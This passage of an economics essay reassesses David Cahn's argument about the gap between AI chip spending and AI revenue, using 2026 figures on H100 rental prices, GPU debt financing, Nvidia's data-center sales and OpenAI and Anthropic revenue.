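| August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn hourly rate | 정 |
| September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn hourly rate | 정 |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of transactions | EconoTimes |
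| October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised rate | EconoTimes |

The rows measure different things, so the table shows the direction of prices better than their exact level. An owner who had to find a new customer in October 2025 could not cover the full cost of the chip, but one with a long contract from 2023 probably could. SemiAnalysis reported in 2026 that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the same rent they had agreed to two or three years earlier. If that rent was close to the going rate of $2.35, and the customer paid for every hour, the owner kept about 24% of it after costs. That is a decent profit, but well below the 60% that Nvidia had advertised.

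The H100's useful life has also turned out longer than many skeptics expected. Useful life affects reported profits, because a company that spreads the cost of a $25,000 GPU over six years records about $4,200 of depreciation a year, while one that spreads it over three years records about $8,300. The investor Michael Burry claimed in 2025 that large technology companies were inflating their profits by assuming that AI chips last too long. But an owner has reason to keep an old chip running for as long as the rent exceeds the cost of housing and powering it. In Nvidia's example that cost is at most $1.11 an hour, again with 80% of the hours rented, so the H100 was still well worth running in October 2026. SemiAnalysis found that some H100 contracts now run through 2028, when chips bought in 2023 will be five years old. Three years is therefore too short an estimate of the chip's useful life,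 though six is still unproven.

Cahn warned in 2024 that buyers overestimated how much value an H100 would keep after three to four years. He was right that newer chips would surpass it, since by September 2026 it rented for about half as much as Nvidia's B200. He did not foresee that a shortage would raise rental prices for both.

Cahn's glut has therefore already come once, in a mild form, between 2024 and late 2025, and another may be starting. On November 30, 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden overhang of supply. SpaceX rents out Nvidia chips on contracts that either side can end with 90 days' notice. It cut its price for small clusters of recent chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the rental market. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease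 on about 50,000 H200s, the H100's successor, and SpaceX is offering them to new customers at 23% below the market rate. JPMorgan expects shipments of AI chips to rise 43% in 2027. A few weeks of falling prices after a steep rise don't establish a glut, but customers give up older chips first.

AI did get cheaper for users in 2026, but not because of the GPU surplus Cahn had expected. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reported that GPU rents rose while the price of AI output fell, and attributed the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Phillips concluded that AI developers are unlikely to make sustained profits soon, because they pay the rising rents and charge the falling prices. That may be too pessimistic, since better software and newer chips produce more output per hour of rent. Still, it puts AI developers at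 risk, and Cahn had counted them among the winners.

### Lenders, guarantors and tenants

In 2023 the large technology companies could pay for most of their GPUs from cash, so most of the losses from a glut would have fallen on their shareholders. Cahn added in *The AI Supply Chain Tug of War* that these companies were also carrying the risk for others. Developers began building a data center only after a technology company signed a 15- or 20-year lease. Most of the debt that paid for GPUs was backed by a rental guarantee from one of these companies, so lenders felt they were lending to Big Tech. He called the arrangement fragile because demand would drop all along the supply chain if the technology companies pulled back.

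Borrowing has grown a great deal since then. According to Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, the largest companies' cash had paid for most of the build-out up to mid-2026, but Oracle, Meta and then Google had turned to debt over the previous year. They forecast more than $7 trillion of AI debt by 2029. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells price data and advice to GPU lenders and has an interest in a large market, so the forecast is best treated as an upper estimate.

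Lenders now provide more of the money, but the risk has not shifted to them as much. Nishball and colleagues found that lenders still insisted on a long contract or guarantee from a large company with a strong credit rating. A typical loan covers 70% to 80% of the cost of the GPUs. If the GPUs lose half their value and the tenant leaves, the owner loses its whole stake and the lender also loses money, unless a guarantor pays.

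The technology giants cannot guarantee trillions of dollars of debt, so Nvidia has begun to offer guarantees. It promises to rent a specialist cloud company's GPUs at a minimum price if nobody else will, and in return it takes a share of any rent above that price. Each guarantee lasts about six years. In one example from Nishball and colleagues, the market rent is $6.75 an hour and the guaranteed minimum is $3.68, so Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, or $1.23 an hour. If customers disappear, the cloud company makes no profit or a small loss, the lender still gets its money, and Nvidia pays for computing it may not need just as its chip sales are falling. Telecom equipment makers also suffered when their customers failed in 2001.

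Investors who lend without a guarantee are the most exposed, and they want higher returns for that risk. CoreWeave, the best-known specialist cloud company, paid 5.9% on a loan backed by a contract with Meta, while its ordinary bonds yielded about 10% in July 2026. By early November, buyers of those bonds wanted yields of 15% to 16%, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026).

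Some startups have taken on risk as well. During the 2026 shortage they had to accept longer contracts than they wanted, and Nishball and colleagues knew of cloud companies that asked for up to the entire rent in advance. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some developers appeared to have committed to too much. Cahn's rule that users gain from a glut holds for those who rent by the hour, but a startup that signed a three-year lease at the peak will, much like an owner, lose money if rents fall.

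## Has the revenue arrived since 2023?

Much more AI revenue has arrived than Cahn assumed, but companies have also bought far more chips. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $131 billion a year, nearly twice the $71 billion that Cahn had generously credited to the whole industry in 2023. Nvidia's data-center sales were running at about $430 billion a year, more than eight times his starting figure. By Cahn's formula, one year's chip purchases would now require about $1.7 trillion in revenue over the chips' lifetime.

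### Nvidia's sales and Cahn's later totals

Cahn's $50 billion was conservative. Nvidia (2024) reported data-center revenue of $18.4 billion for the quarter that ended on January 28, 2024, a run rate of about $74 billion. The required revenue is four times that, or $294 billion, and subtracting Cahn's tally leaves a gap of $223 billion instead of $129 billion.

The $18.4 billion included networking equipment as well as GPUs. Nvidia's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* attributes the growth to GPU systems and to InfiniBand, the networking equipment that connects them. If networking made up a fifth of that revenue, as in Nvidia's 2023 example of a data center, GPU sales alone ran at about $59 billion a year, still above Cahn's forecast.

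Cahn has since repeated the calculation three times, each time multiplying a forecast of Nvidia's run-rate sales by four. The table compares his forecasts with Nvidia's actual run rate.

| Cahn's estimate | Required revenue | Nvidia sales he assumed (per year) | Nvidia's actual data-center pace (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $200 billion | $50 billion | $74 billion (quarter to January 2024) |
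| June 2024 | $600 billion | $150 billion | $142 billion (quarter to January 2025) |
| June 2025 | $840 billion | $210 billion | About $245 billion (quarter to January 2026) |
| July 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $375 billion | $430 billion (quarter to October 2026) |
| **All four** | **Roughly $3 trillion** | | |

The January 2025 pace comes from Nvidia (2025), which reported $35.6 billion of data-center revenue for the quarter. The January 2026 pace is an estimate based on the $68.1 billion of total revenue Nvidia reported for that quarter and the share that came from data centers in the quarter before, about 90%.

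Nvidia has already passed Cahn's latest forecast. It took in $107.6 billion in data center revenue in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Adjusting for the extra week in that next quarter, and assuming that data centers keep their 93% share of revenue, the annual run rate for data centers would be about $450 billion and the required revenue about $1.8 trillion.

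In his July 2026 update on the dcahn newsletter, Cahn added up his four totals to get the $3 trillion. He conceded in a footnote that the sum should use each year's actual sales, not the year-end pace. This correction lowers the sum somewhat. Nvidia's revenue from all its products, including gaming cards, was $191.4 billion over its fiscal years 2024 and 2025. Four times that is $766 billion, compared with $800 billion for Cahn's first two totals combined.

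Cahn has also changed what the second doubling means. In 2023, it accounted for a 50% margin for the GPU users alone, but in 2026 he described it as a margin for the cloud provider and the AI company combined.

The newer definition is easier to satisfy. Suppose end customers pay $1.5 trillion, the computing costs $750 billion to provide, and cloud providers keep 20 cents of each dollar of rent. AI companies then pay $937.5 billion in rent, which leaves them a gross margin of 37.5%. For them to keep the 50% margin that Cahn assumed in 2023, end customers would have to pay almost $1.9 trillion.

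### Other chips, memory and the cloud companies' budgets

Cahn now expects a formula based on Nvidia's sales to increasingly underestimate the revenue needed. Google's TPUs and other custom chips also have to earn back their cost, but they aren't included in Nvidia's revenue. Memory has also become much more expensive, which raises the cost of a data center per dollar of GPUs. If Nvidia's products fell from 50% to 45% of the total cost, the $1.5 trillion would become $1.67 trillion.

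He also reached $1.5 trillion by taking the large cloud companies' data center spending in 2026, which most forecasts put at around $750 billion, and doubling it for the margin. The $750 billion figure is reasonable. Fortune (2026) reported in February that these companies were budgeting nearly $700 billion, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jensen Huang Said Compute Equals Revenue* (2026) cited a Goldman Sachs estimate of $765 billion in May.

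However, the two methods agree partly by luck, because Cahn's cross-check includes spending unrelated to AI and leaves out a large group of GPU buyers. The large cloud companies had announced plans to spend $725 billion, but only $545 billion of that was for AI, according to 24/7 Wall St. Doubling the AI portion gives $1.09 trillion. The buyers left out are specialist AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses, which provided $47.5 billion, or 44%, of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter to October.

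Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has also said that Nvidia gets about $35 of every $50 spent on AI infrastructure, or 70%, while Cahn's first doubling implies a share of 50%. At 70%, sales of $375 billion would imply a required revenue of only $1.07 trillion. The two shares aren't quite comparable, since Cahn's total also includes the cost of running the data center, but the difference is large enough to matter.

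### Two ways to misread the totals

A Tom's Hardware headline misstated the $600 billion as a yearly requirement, though the article explained Cahn's two doublings correctly. If the chips in his 2024 estimate last four years, they would need to earn about $150 billion a year.

The $1.5 trillion in Cahn's newsletter is the required revenue. Companies' spending on AI is half of that, about $750 billion. Mistaking the $1.5 trillion for spending and doubling it for the margin gives $3 trillion, which happens to match Cahn's cumulative total, so the error is easy to miss.

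### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI's revenue has grown about fiftyfold since Cahn listed it as $1 billion. Its annual revenue was $3.4 billion by the time of his June 2024 sequel and had passed $10 billion a year later, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, its revenue was $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

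OpenAI's growth then stalled. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put the company's run rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, with quarterly performance nearly 20% below its projections. But Mills (2026) had reported in *Scoop* on September 29 that annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. Either that figure was much too high or Mills's sources were measuring something else. The discrepancy is a good reason to be wary of leaked revenue figures, including those Cahn relies on.

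Anthropic, which Cahn left out of the 2023 tally, is now the larger of the two. According to the technology analyst Evans (2026), its run-rate revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026 and then to $47 billion. Cahn cited a rumored $60 billion in July. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the company's filing gives about $81 billion as of October 31, 2026.

Anthropic calculates that run rate by scaling up 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscription charges, using internal data that no outsider has verified. It recorded revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year, and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Because the company is growing so fast, its run rate is well above what it has earned in any year.

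In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) counted $100 billion of annualized revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic together by July. The latest figures add up to $131 billion, but they aren't fully comparable because, as Evans points out, Anthropic reports revenue before paying the partners that run its models for customers, while OpenAI reports it after such payments. Cahn wanted to know what end customers pay, so Anthropic's method fits better, and OpenAI's figure may be somewhat low.

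Cahn credits AI coding with giving companies a clearer way to make money from data centers. In June 2025 he estimated the revenue of all AI coding products at about $3 billion a year. He also wrote in 2026 that his first post had noted OpenAI's dominance of AI revenue, but he made that observation in the 2024 sequel. OpenAI had the smallest entry in the 2023 essay's revenue tally.

The other entries are much harder to check. A cloud provider's AI revenue can mix sales of its own products with income from renting computing power to AI companies, and Meta's and Apple's returns may be included in advertising and phone sales, as Appenzeller's argument would suggest. The best available assessment is probably Cahn's own. In June 2025 he wrote that his estimates of the big technology companies' AI revenue had, "if anything", been too high. His 2024 estimate of a $500 billion gap assumed about $100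 billion in AI revenue, most of it from those companies, so the real gap then was presumably larger.

### Revenue against the yearly requirement

If companies had kept buying chips at the pace Cahn assumed in 2023, most of his gap would now be gone. After four years at that pace, the chips in use would need to generate $200 billion a year in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic would cover about two thirds of that, leaving $69 billion to come from Microsoft, Google, Meta and everyone else.

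But chip purchases did not stay at that pace. A fair comparison would use the annual revenue required from all the chips bought since 2023. That amount depends on how long the chips last and when they begin operating.

| Assumption | Revenue needed in 2026 | Share covered by $131 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Chips last four years and start work at the beginning of the year of purchase | $785 billion | 17% |
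| Chips last four years and start work a year later | $410 billion | 32% |
| Chips last six years and start work a year later | $273 billion | 48% |

The $785 billion figure is too high, since a chip that arrives in December can't earn money earlier that year. The two lower figures understate the requirement because they leave out the 2026 purchases, and they will rise steeply once those chips are in use. If chips last four years, the requirement for 2027 would be at least $785 billion, before counting anything bought that year.

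Revenue has nevertheless grown much faster than chip sales in percentage terms. OpenAI and Anthropic now earn more than 100 times the $1 billion of revenue that Cahn could list in 2023, while Nvidia's data-center sales have grown about tenfold since the quarter that prompted the essay. If those growth rates continued, revenue would catch up within a few years, but growth can stall quickly, as OpenAI's did in the autumn.

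### Have the chips from 2023 paid off?

We can't tell from total revenue whether the chips bought in 2023 have earned back their cost. When someone pays for ChatGPT in 2026, OpenAI may produce the answers on new chips, using a model that came from research done on older chips. There is no obvious way to divide the subscription revenue between the new chips and the older ones.

One method is to divide revenue in proportion to spending. The 2023 purchases account for about 6% of Cahn's four totals, so they would get roughly $8 billion of the $131 billion, far below the $50 billion a year they need over a four-year life. But the 2023 chips arguably made the later products possible and should get credit for some of the revenue from newer chips. Depending on how much credit they get, the 2023 purchases can show a large loss or a profit on the same total sales.

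Rent is easier to trace to particular chips, so the H100 rental prices discussed earlier are better evidence of what the chips' owners earned. But these prices don't show whether the money came from end customers, because a startup can also pay rent with money from investors.

Adding up more companies' revenue can also count the same money more than once, so a total that includes cloud rent could be far too high. Suppose a programmer pays a coding startup $20, the startup pays Anthropic $12 to use its model, and Anthropic pays a cloud provider $6 for computing. The three companies report $38 of AI revenue between them, but the customer paid only $20. The same double counting can happen within the $131 billion if a business buys from OpenAI or Anthropic and resells the service, although the total then also leaves out the reseller's markup.

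OpenAI had an operating loss of about $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to GameBusiness.jp's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026). Its costs were therefore about $21 billion, and its customers paid for less than half of them. Cahn's question about the "customer's customer" was meant to expose this situation.

Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. It told investors that it was profitable in the third quarter on an adjusted basis, which leaves out some costs, according to Dina's *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (2026). It still had an operating loss of $567 million, according to a headline carried by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026). That is about 3 cents for each dollar of revenue.

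However, Anthropic has promised to spend far more. EconoTimes reports that the company has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure, and must make some of the payments even if it doesn't use the capacity. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. For computing to take only half of Anthropic's revenue, as Cahn's formula assumes, the company will need about $141 billion over that year, 75% more than its October run rate. That is plausible for a company that grew ninefold in ten months, but *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that Anthropic also warns in its filing that growth may slow sharply.
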